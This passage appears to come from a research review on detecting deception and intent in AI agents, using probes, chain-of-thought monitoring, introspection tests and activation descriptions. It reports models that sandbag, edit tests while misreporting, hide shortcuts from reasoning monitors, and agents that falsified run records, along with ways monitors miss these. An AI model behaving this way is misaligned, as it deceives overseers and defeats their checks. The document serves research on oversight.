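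The answers marked as correct in these datasets can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the marked answers in a later dataset of the same kind. The model's output disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest. Some of the supposed lies were therefore probably correct answers marked wrong.

With people and animals, we can usually work out any one of belief, desire and action from the other two. Because we know that hungry dogs want food, we can infer that one ignoring a covered bowl probably does not know there is food inside. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so the same behaviour fits many combinations of belief and aim. A model that only chats does very little except talk, so if it contradicts itself between conversations, there may be no action to show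 which statement it believes. Agents' actions give researchers more evidence. An agent that tells the user a file is safe to delete, but secretly copies it first, has given some evidence that it doubts its own advice.

The same researchers warn that a prompt can change what a model believes. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it did not stick to the claim in the same way. If the first instruction changed its belief, Gemini was mistaken, not lying. Common labelling rules overlook this possibility. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gives a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly, which assumes that the belief stays the same when the instructions change.

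Hollinsworth and colleagues label only knowing falsehoods, so they do not have to decide what a model wants, but they still need evidence of what it believes. They accept three kinds: the conversation clearly states the fact, the model states it once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising, since a detector of knowing falsehoods could help catch deception, but they add that role-play and changes of belief still cause problems. An agent can also mislead a user with true statements, or say something false because the user asked for a story.

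Goals may be even harder to label. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that probing for goals assumes researchers can list and specify them in advance. A tennis player who wants to win may or may not also want to win by a certain margin, and much of their behaviour will look the same either way.

### Checking what a model believes

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether model organisms believe the opposite of what they say. They studied seven families of organisms built by earlier researchers and found limited evidence of this for most of them. An organism trained to deny a secret may have learned only to produce the denial.

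They therefore built their 13 organisms to mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning, and discarded responses that did not clearly mention it. They also tested some of the organisms on new tasks where the belief would matter. One version of the organism that believes the user is a man or a woman acted on that belief in 78% of cases. The organisms that deliberately underperform on maths problems in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview question. A model that had learned only a fixed denial would not be expected to do any of this.

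This kind of check is circular, because showing that an organism is lying first requires some way to detect its real belief. As a result, the test left out any lie that the organism never wrote about. This gave the judge of written reasoning an advantage over the probes on these organisms, since the judge would presumably have done worst on those lies.

The probes' low scores on the organisms could mean that lies learned in training differ from prompted ones, or that these particular secrets are hard to detect. To find out, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender as an instruction. The probe that averages its score over the response still did no better than guessing, so training cannot fully explain its failure. But the probe on the question "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed secret, so its lower score on the trained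 organisms seems to result from the training.

Hollinsworth and colleagues had better results with the two organisms that denied having the same goal, although only one of them had it. The probe scored the two denials differently, which wording and topic cannot explain. The probe is also unlikely to have learned which organism was speaking, because its training data came from elsewhere and its score compares "yes" with "no" within the same organism. This is good evidence that a probe can detect something about the model itself. The probe may be detecting that the denial is false, whether the organism makes it to mislead the user or because training made denial automatic.

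A lie detector can also miss harmful intentions that involve no lie. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes an "intent probe" that reads a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In the middle layers, the probe flagged 96% of cases for a model that behaves as a liar, 21% for a sincere "fanatic", and 33% for an honest comparison model. If an agent sincerely thought it right to sabotage a project, such a probe might flag it no more often than an honest agent.

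### What would justify calling it intent

To show that a probe detects an agent's intention to mislead, researchers could begin with two runs in which a coding agent makes the same change to a test and sends the same report, saying that it updated the test and everything passes. In one run, the agent has read a document that says the test was wrong, and in the other, one that says it was right. If the probe reads only the report, as in Kwon's design, the wording can't reveal which document the agent read. Researchers would need many versions of each document and would have to evaluate the probe on versions not in its training data.

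They would then have to check that the agent believed what it read. They could ask it to write a second program that depends on the same rule, and see whether that program follows the original test or the agent's altered one. This check would not favour a detector that reads the agent's written reasoning, as searching that reasoning would.

An agent can know that a report is misleading without wanting it to mislead. To separate the two, researchers could tell the agent that the user reads every changed line. An agent that leaves edits out of its reports from habit would probably write the same report. One that was trying to hide the edit would have a reason to change its approach, perhaps by admitting the edit or by disguising it in the code. The probe's score should be higher for the agent that adapts than for the one acting from habit.

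Intervening on the activations would test whether the state the probe reads contributes to the hiding. If it does, removing that state should make the agent mention the edit and otherwise work as well as before, while removing random directions of the same size should not. A good probe could fail this test because it may detect a reliable by-product of deception rather than the intention itself. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it.

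Finally, the probe should work on kinds of deception that were absent from its training, using a threshold set beforehand and agents that were not instructed to deceive. Some of these cases should involve no false statements, because an agent can intend to mislead without making any. If a probe flags an agent that lies about changing a test but not one that carefully avoids the subject, it has learned to detect false statements rather than intent to mislead.

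## Whether an agent's written plans match what it does

If an agent writes that it is going to hide an edit, and then hides it, a monitor hardly needs a probe. But reading an agent's plans only helps if what it writes is related to what it does. Anscombe's example shows two ways it might be. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine when his list says butter. He has made a mistake in his shopping, and changing the list won't fix it. But if the detective's record says butter, the record is wrong and the detective should correct it.

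An agent's written reasoning could work like a shopping list, which guides what the shopper buys, or like a detective's record of what the shopper bought. "I will fix the parser and leave the tests alone" looks like a shopping list. "I am changing this check because the test has a typo" is partly a record, because it describes what led to the edit and is false if something else did. If an agent edits a test after planning to leave the tests alone, one could point this out and see what it changes. An agent that restores the test is treating the plan as a list, while one that rewrites the plan to allow the edit is treating it more like a record. An agent might also write a plan to mislead whoever reads it, as a shopper who knows about the detective might write a list for the detective to find. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a similar reason to falsify entries in their run records.

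An agent's text can fail to match its actions in three ways. The agent may act for a reason it never writes down, write a plan it doesn't carry out, or make a choice and then write a justification for it. Researchers often call all three "unfaithful" reasoning, but they require different experiments and support different conclusions about intent.

### Reasons the agent leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions in prompts that pushed them towards a particular answer, for instance by making (A) the right answer to every sample question. The models acted on these influences without mentioning them in their explanations, as Wang (2026) recounts in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*. Anthropic did a similar experiment in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint that gave away the answer, it mentioned the hint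 about a quarter of the time.

These results show that a monitor can't assume a model is doing nothing wrong just because its written reasoning mentions nothing wrong. They are weaker evidence that the model has hidden intentions. A row of (A)s may push a model towards (A) the way slow music keeps customers in a shop. The music partly explains why the customers stayed, but they would not give it as an answer to Anscombe's "Why?", and they did not intend to let it influence them. Using a hint is more like copying from an answer key, which people do on purpose. But a model can copy an answer without writing anything about it, so it may leave out the hint without trying to hide it.

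### Plans the agent does not carry out

Agents nearly always do what they say when they act immediately afterwards. Wang had language models play poker and state each decision on a labelled line before making the move. Claude Haiku 4.5 then made a different move in 0.7% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 1.8% and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4%, although DeepSeek wrote the line in only 62% of its responses. When Wang instead searched the models' ordinary prose for phrases like "should raise", Claude and Gemini seemed to contradict themselves 26% and 22% of the time. Most of these contradictions were measurement errors, because a player who writes that calling is possible but raising is better has mentioned two moves, and the search often picked the wrong one. A monitor that looks for suspicious phrases could easily make the same mistake with an agent that considers editing a test and decides against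 it.

The decision line and the move are parts of one response, so the agent has almost no opportunity to depart from its decision. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied much longer stretches of work. They had three models write a plan for each task and then carry out the task in an ordinary agent loop, where the plan stayed in view but was not enforced. A program then checked whether the agent had completed every step the program could score, in the stated order. Extra actions were not penalized. The table shows the share of runs that kept to the plan.

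| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |

The agents kept to longer plans less often, partly because a longer plan has more steps to drop. In the household tasks, DeepSeek kept to 37% of its plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven. The second figure is close to the 24% or so expected if every step had the same chance of being followed. Gemma's rate fell from 50% to 5%, far below the 36% or so expected on the same assumption. Gemma may have been losing track of the longer plans, or writing them for tasks that were harder to plan.

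All these figures are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs often disagreed about whether the agent had kept to its plan. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Departing from a plan can also be sensible. An agent that plans to look for a mug in the drawer and then the cupboard should skip the cupboard if it finds the mug in the drawer.

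Still, the plans don't seem to have guided the agents very much. DeepSeek completed 48% of the household tasks with a plan and 44% without one, and it did slightly worse on the software tasks with a plan. When Oota and colleagues used software that broke each task into subgoals and made the agent work through them, DeepSeek completed 84% of the household tasks. That software also changed how the agent made its plans, which may explain some of the gain, but the result suggests that many of the agents' departures from their plans were not improvements.

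None of this shows that the plans were insincere, since people often fail to do what they sincerely intend. Someone may buy flour and eggs for a cake, then have a busy week and never bake it. Buying the ingredients still suggests that they meant to. Behavior can also match an intention by accident. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person intends to skip breakfast but skips it only because they forgot about it, so they did not skip it intentionally. Similarly, an agent may plan to stop after three attempts but stop there only because it has run out of its token allowance. A high score on a test like the one Oota and colleagues used would therefore not prove that the plan caused the agent's behavior.

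### Reasons that come after the choice

Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether one agent's appeal to "backward compatibility" was an excuse or a misunderstanding. It would help to know whether the agent decided on the edit before or after it thought of the argument. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. Like Arghal and colleagues, they had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid, and the model reasoned in writing before each move. They cut the reasoning off at nearly 100,000 points across 1,276 moves, made the model choose a direction immediately at each point, and recorded the probability it gave each direction.

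The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 92% in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 cases where the model explicitly stated its choice, its preference had almost always settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

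A lot of the writing therefore comes after the preference has stopped changing. Some of it may be justification, but it may also be checking, which can confirm an earlier answer without rationalising it. Okcu and colleagues define the halfway point as the point after which no further change occurred, so it can only be identified in hindsight. The chance of a change between one interruption and the next fell gradually, from 13% near the start to 2% near the end, which looks more like a preference growing firmer than a single moment of decision. An agent that has to name a direction can also do so without having settled on one.

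The result suggests that at least some of the writing contributes to the model's choice, since the model began with only a weak preference and developed a strong one as it wrote. Esakkiraja and colleagues, by contrast, could usually read a model's choice about tools before it had written anything. The two findings are compatible if the user's request made that choice fairly obvious, whereas a route through a grid takes some working out.

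Wang had poker-playing agents write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they would need for the bet to be worthwhile, a rule for deciding, and then their decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance at 42% and the chance it needed at 16.7%. Under the rule it had just written, it should have raised, but it only matched the bet and explained that its hand had "marginal strength".

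Wang found 218 decisions in which Claude's inputs were plausible and its rule was right but the decision didn't follow from them. In all but one, Claude was more cautious than its rule. A player who was just bad at comparing numbers would have erred in both directions. When Wang told Claude to apply the rule mechanically, these errors fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so Claude had often been able to follow the rule but hadn't done so. The written rule evidently didn't settle those decisions, and a general tendency to play safe seems a better explanation. The remark about marginal strength might be an accurate report of that tendency, or it might just be something poker players say. DeepSeek-Reasoner made far fewer of these errors, so they aren't inherent to written reasoning.

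### When the writing does some of the work

The most direct way to test whether an agent's writing affects its actions is to change the writing. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting models' reasoning short, rewording it or adding mistakes. Okcu and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision. When they then made the model choose, it followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing its activations had much less effect, even where probes could easily decode the relevant information from them. Text can only affect the action through the activations, so better edits to the activations might have worked. Still, what was guiding this agent was easier to find in the text than in the activations.

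Writing also seems to help a model act on its judgements. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) includes tasks that a model can't do without a tool. A version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly often judged correctly that it needed the tool but didn't call it. This was 42.58 percentage points more common than calling the tool without having judged that it was needed. For the version that reasons in writing first, the difference was 1.96 points. The two versions were trained differently, so the writing may not be the only reason for the smaller gap. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) finds the same kind of failure inside models. In up to 54% of cases, a model either called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it did. Most of these mismatches arose because the model registered the need internally but did not act on it.

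If a model has to write in order to do something, a monitor should be able to learn something about what it is doing by reading what it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, recommends reading models' reasoning for "the intent to misbehave" in this hope, but warns that the opportunity may be fragile. The hinted questions are a poor guide to agents because a model can copy an answer without writing any steps. The agents in the Hugging Face attack spent several hours working out how a scorer operated, which took many written steps, and METR learned what they believed largely by reading those steps.

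How long this will last depends on what models can do without writing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), from OpenAI, examines that ability and how well a model can control what goes into its reasoning. Models better at predicting text can do more without writing, and some changes to their design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, can give it more control over its reasoning, and so can training on text from other models. OpenAI considers both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

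A model that can't keep a subject out of its written reasoning when told to would also have trouble hiding a plan there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found that leading reasoning models had little control over their reasoning. However, Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a great deal of control, and that nobody knew because the test did not exist when the model came out.

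Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that by September 2026, safety researchers were saying OpenAI's Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable have since weakened in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing.

### Penalising what the model writes

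Training can also directly make what a model writes differ from what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, states that the run was small and produced no released model.

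Over the run, shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

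If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. That drop is much smaller than 61%, so the model probably often went on mentioning shortcuts in fewer or milder words. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

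An agent's written reasoning can help produce most of what it does and still leave out one thing, provided the agent doesn't need to write about that thing in order to do it. A shopping list can work the same way. If a shopper's family complains whenever "chocolate" is on the list but never looks in the bag, the shopper soon buys chocolate without writing it down. The list still guides the rest of the shopping, but it no longer shows whether the shopper will buy chocolate. Taking a familiar shortcut requires very little writing, which is presumably why the penalty could remove mentions of the shortcut without stopping the agent from taking it.

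The figures don't show what happened to the model's intentions. It may have kept planning shortcuts but learned to leave the plans out of the text, or it may have learned to take shortcuts out of habit, without planning them. Blocking the usual shortcut would help distinguish these possibilities, because a model that was still planning would be more likely to find another. In either case, a monitor reading the text would miss more than before. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

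### A changed mind or an insincere plan

Suppose an agent writes that it will leave the tests alone and report any that look wrong. An hour later, it edits a test and says nothing. The agent may have changed its plan, lost track of it, or never intended to follow it.

Forgetting is the easiest explanation to check. Researchers could go back to the point just before the edit, repeat the plan to the agent, and let it continue. If it had forgotten, it should now report the test. They could also look at what it did in the meantime. Notes on suspicious tests, for example, would be good evidence that it once meant to write the report.

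Researchers could test for a change of mind with the method of Okcu and colleagues, interrupting the agent as soon as it has written the plan and making it choose between editing and reporting. If it chooses to edit, the plan was probably insincere from the start. Choosing to report would be much weaker evidence that the plan was sincere, because models tend to continue in line with what they have just written. The agent might choose to report even if the plan was never going to guide its later actions.

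A better test is to tell the agent, before it plans, about anything it could discover later that might change its mind. For example, an agent might intend to report bad tests, then discover that a particular test can't be satisfied or that reporting it would mean failing the task. If such discoveries were what changed its mind, an agent that knows about them in advance should openly plan to edit the test, or at least say that it is considering it. If it still plans to report the test and then edits it, no discovery explains the switch. That would not quite prove the plan was insincere, because people also give in to temptation without learning anything new, and an agent might do something similar.

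Researchers could check whether an agent writes its plan for a reviewer by telling it in some runs that a reviewer will read the plan before it can start work, and in others that nobody will. A sincere plan should be much the same in both. If the agent promises to leave the tests alone only when it expects a reader, but edits them equally often in both kinds of run, then it wrote the plan for the reviewer. This comparison could miss some insincere plans, because an agent that suspects someone will read its plan anyway has every reason to keep writing them.

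## Whether a model can report its own intentions

One could ask an agent what it intends instead of inferring its intentions from its plans and edits. This usually works with people. Someone kneeling behind a sofa can say that they are looking for an earring without first checking what their hands are doing. Anscombe thought that knowing what one is doing "without observation" was a mark of intentional action. A man who knows that he is sawing a plank, but not that the plank belongs to Smith, is not intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

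Davidson thought a person can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he is making it intentionally. He still knows what he is trying to do, which is most of what a user would want to learn from an agent.

An agent asked why it changed a test might instead look back over the transcript and think of a plausible reason, which any other model could also do. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, would not count this as introspection. They require a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computing or less. They had models reason about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each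 token. The models could seem to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one. A model can guess that its temperature is high because its text is erratic, but anyone else who reads the text can make the same guess.

A question about future action can prompt a decision rather than a report of one. People asked whether they are going to a party usually think about the party, not about their own minds, and if they haven't decided yet, they decide. An agent that answers "no" to "Will you edit the test?" may likewise be deciding for the first time. Its answer could be sincere and even predict what it does, but it would not be a report of an intention it already had. To find out whether a model can report an existing state, researchers need to know what state it is in, and one way is to put the state there themselves.

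### Putting a word in the model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether nine Claude models could report their own intentions. The most capable were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Lindsey asks the model what word comes to mind when it reads a sentence, but fills in a random word, such as "bread", in place of its answer. Lindsey then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually says it was an accident. This is correct, but it isn't evidence of introspection, because "bread" would look out of place to anyone who read the conversation.

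Lindsey then reruns the conversation, but adds a representation of bread to the model's activations while it is reading the sentence, before "bread" appears. This representation is the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", minus the average for the same request about other words. The model now tends to say that it meant to say the word, and makes up a reason for having thought of it. In the "bread" example, the reason was so odd that the model took it back, but in another example the reason sounded plausible and the model stood by it.

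Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the matching concept made the model less likely to call the word an accident. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but many of the other models showed it too. As a control, Lindsey added the concept of an unrelated word, to make sure that changing the activations was not enough by itself to produce the effect. Adding the matching concept later, while the model was processing the question about the word, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, which it could not have done if the added concept had overwritten the original text in its activations.

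There are two ways a model could judge whether it meant a word. It could work out from the preceding text what it would have said, or it could use what it had computed at the time. The text was the same with and without the added concept, so a model that relied only on the text would have given the same answer in both cases. The answer changed, so it must have depended partly on the model's earlier state. This makes the result better evidence of self-knowledge than an explanation that a model composes from the transcript. A developer might hope to use the same kind of check to detect words that someone else has put into an agent's output.

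But the check can go wrong. Lindsey wrote "bread" in both versions, and in the second the model claimed the word as its own. People make similar mistakes. In experiments on "choice blindness", a person picks the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph. The person often then explains why they chose the face they had rejected.

It is also unclear whether the earlier state was an intention. The added representation came from moments when the model was about to talk about bread, so it plausibly acts like a plan to say the word. But it may just activate the concept of bread. A person who has been thinking about bread and blurts out the word in a meeting will know where it came from, even though they didn't mean to say it.

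### Thinking of one thing while writing another

In another experiment, Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. In a second version, the models were told *not* to think about aquariums. Lindsey measured how similar the activations on each copied word were to the model's representation of aquariums. Every model represented the subject more strongly when told to think about it, though most still represented it somewhat when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. A remark such as "I often think about aquariums" had a much weaker effect, so merely mentioning the word does not explain the result.

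In older models, the representation was still present in the last layer, where it could push the model towards saying the word, but in Opus 4.1 it had faded by then. Opus 4.1 could apparently keep a subject active on request without being about to mention it. Lindsey points out that this may not require any awareness of the state, and that it probably uses much the same machinery as talking about the subject. The finding does suggest that researchers could clarify the experiment with "bread" by telling a model to think about bread but not mention it, and then filling in "bread" as its answer. A model that keeps track of what it meant to say should disown the word. If it accepts the word, it was only keeping track of what it had in mind.

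In other studies, researchers ask models about their general tendencies. As Lindsey recounts, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices by giving randomly assigned weights to different features of the options. The models could then report the weights accurately without having seen any of their own choices. This is fairly literally knowledge without observation, but it concerns a standing preference rather than an intention to do a particular thing. Laine and colleagues came closer to intentions by asking models which of two equally applicable rules they would follow in a given situation. The models did only slightly better than chance, which may be because they couldn't read their own plans or because nothing had settled which rule they would follow.

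### What could pass for introspection

Much of the debate has been about a simpler test, in which Lindsey tells the model that someone may have injected a "thought" into its activations and asks whether it detects one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it used the word. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. In one of the stranger failures, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed".

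Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviews a year of research on this test and repeats earlier experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. Models also often deny having mental states because they identify as AI systems, so a "no" may come from this habit rather than from a failure to detect anything. Lindsey saw signs of this too, since some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse requests.

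The simplest alternative to introspection is that an injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and the injections did not make it say "yes" more often. *Introspection or entropy?* applies a similar test to open models. It compares the shift towards "yes" on the question about injected thoughts with the shift on unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models do not show genuine introspection.

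vgel, Vaněk and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, are more positive about an open model with 32 billion parameters. Asked directly, it almost always said "no", but vgel and colleagues found that the injection slightly raised the probability of "yes". With a more informative prompt, its sensitivity to injections rose to 39.9%. Unrelated questions showed smaller shifts. The model's answers also contained information about which of nine concepts had been injected, up to 1.36 bits out of a possible 3.17, which a general tendency to say "yes" would not explain.

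Another possibility is that models notice something odd without recognizing that it is inside them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models could not reliably tell an altered internal state from an altered input. The paper also re-examined a test in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well, so the models' success did not show that they had special access to their own internal states.

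The result with "bread" withstands some of these objections better than the test with injected thoughts does. A general sense that something is odd should make a model more likely to call the word an accident, not less, and a tendency to say "yes" would not depend on whether the added concept matched the word. But Singh and colleagues' comparison between states and inputs would still be useful. If a sentence about a bakery made the model accept "bread" just as readily, the model might be judging whether the word suited what it had been reading, and the injection might work by making an ordinary sentence seem to be about bread. The model's ability to copy the sentence exactly does not rule this out.

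Shiller thinks that researchers still cannot draw definite conclusions, partly because outsiders cannot run these tests on the most promising models. Only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude. Since ordinary mechanisms can produce similar behaviour in open models, Shiller argues that researchers with access to closed models need to show that those models are different.

### Turning activations into sentences

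Researchers can also have one model describe another's activations, so that they do not have to rely on what the second model says about itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives a single activation, in place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second copy sees only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activation. If $h$ is the original activation, $V(h)$ the description and $R$ the reconstruction, training reduces the average error

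$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2\right]$$

The second copy learns to reconstruct activations more accurately, and the first is rewarded for descriptions that make this possible. Before this stage, both copies are trained on summaries of ordinary text so that the descriptions start out readable. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

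Nobody has to label activations as beliefs or goals, as they would to train a probe. But the training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, not for being true, and they often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, not for claims about what the model was thinking.

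They therefore tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about the carrot, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, replacing "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese", and had the second copy turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activations, about half of its lines changed as intended, including one that ended in "a ferocious mouse". Some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit did not always give the model a coherent new plan.

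Another edit changed what the model seemed to believe. A user asked for an odd number, but the standing instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions did mention it, and portrayed the model as still weighing odd against even. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and adding the resulting difference to the activations, made the model much more likely to give an odd number. The edit named no number, so it can't have worked just by making a particular answer more likely.

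Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to look for an unspoken belief that the model was being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". For each transcript, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of them indicated it. This happened more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both turned out to be about designing tests.

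Such a belief affects how we should interpret the model's behaviour, although it is not an intention. If the model left Kyle alone because it thought the situation was fake, we can infer little from its restraint about what it would do in a real one. The descriptions do not establish whether this was its reason. As jaisood points out in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a description can name an influence on a model but not show whether the model would have acted differently without it.

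### Which states a model can report

A model might be able to report only some of its states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which. They drew on a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its work automatically, while a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace" and becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control.

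To find something similar in a model, they measured how a small change to the activations at one token affects the final layer at that token and later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. Averaging over a thousand texts separates a general readiness to say a word from whatever makes the model say it in a particular text. Applying $J_\ell$ to a new activation gives a ranked list of words that the activation inclines the model to say at some point, even if it never says them. These word-like states account for less than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations.

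Gurnee and colleagues chose these states only because the model was ready to put them into words, but found that it also reasons with them. When a question depended on how many legs an ant has, replacing the state for "ant" with the one for "spider" changed the answer from 6 to 8. Suppressing the states left most basic abilities intact but made complex reasoning much harder. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new states largely reversed the improvement. This is fairly good evidence that what a model is ready to say about its conduct can also guide that conduct.

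Another result points the other way. While a model was reading a passage in Spanish, Gurnee and colleagues replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, but it continued the passage in Spanish. Different internal states therefore controlled its report and its writing. If the same can happen with an agent's aims, an agent could sincerely report that it was repairing a program while some more automatic process was making the test pass by another route. It would then lack the knowledge of what it was doing that Anscombe thought every intentional action involves, so one could conclude that it was not intentionally cheating. Someone who takes intentions to be patterns in behaviour would be more likely to conclude that the agent was intentionally cheating and was wrong about its own intentions.

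Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues are enthusiastic on the whole, and one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory in neuroscience, note that information enters the workspace suddenly and completely in people, and that this has yet to be fully demonstrated in a model. Later analyses partly demonstrated it by showing ambiguous evidence quickly giving way to one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache also point out that when a model explains how it added two numbers, its explanation bears little relation to the method it used. People also often invent explanations of their own thinking.

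In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that models can report and reason with some of their states. They are less sure that these states form a single connected system. The states might become reportable in many unrelated ways and appear to belong together only because one method found them all. In that case, a model's ability to report which animal it is thinking of would be little reason to expect that it can report what it is trying to do.

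They also point out that the method relies on the model's vocabulary, which has separate entries for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" but none that distinguish a dog that does something from a dog that has something done to it. This seriously limits the method's use for identifying intentions. In a model trained to write malicious code, the method turned up the words "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues call these signatures of the model's intentions, with good reason, since they knew how they had trained it. In an unfamiliar agent, "trick" could mean that the agent plans to trick the user, suspects that the user is tricking it, or has noticed a clever trick in the code.

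### When a description mentions an intention

Unlike a probe score or a list of words, a description in full sentences can express these differences, such as whether a model *plans* to mislead someone or *suspects* that someone is misleading it. But such claims about attitude are also the hardest to check. The model that writes the descriptions learned from human text, which is full of people wanting and planning things, and it may use the same words for a state that only makes an action more likely. If the activation comes from a story, the plan may belong to a character in it. A description that mentions an intention is therefore a good reason to look for one, but weak evidence that the agent has it.

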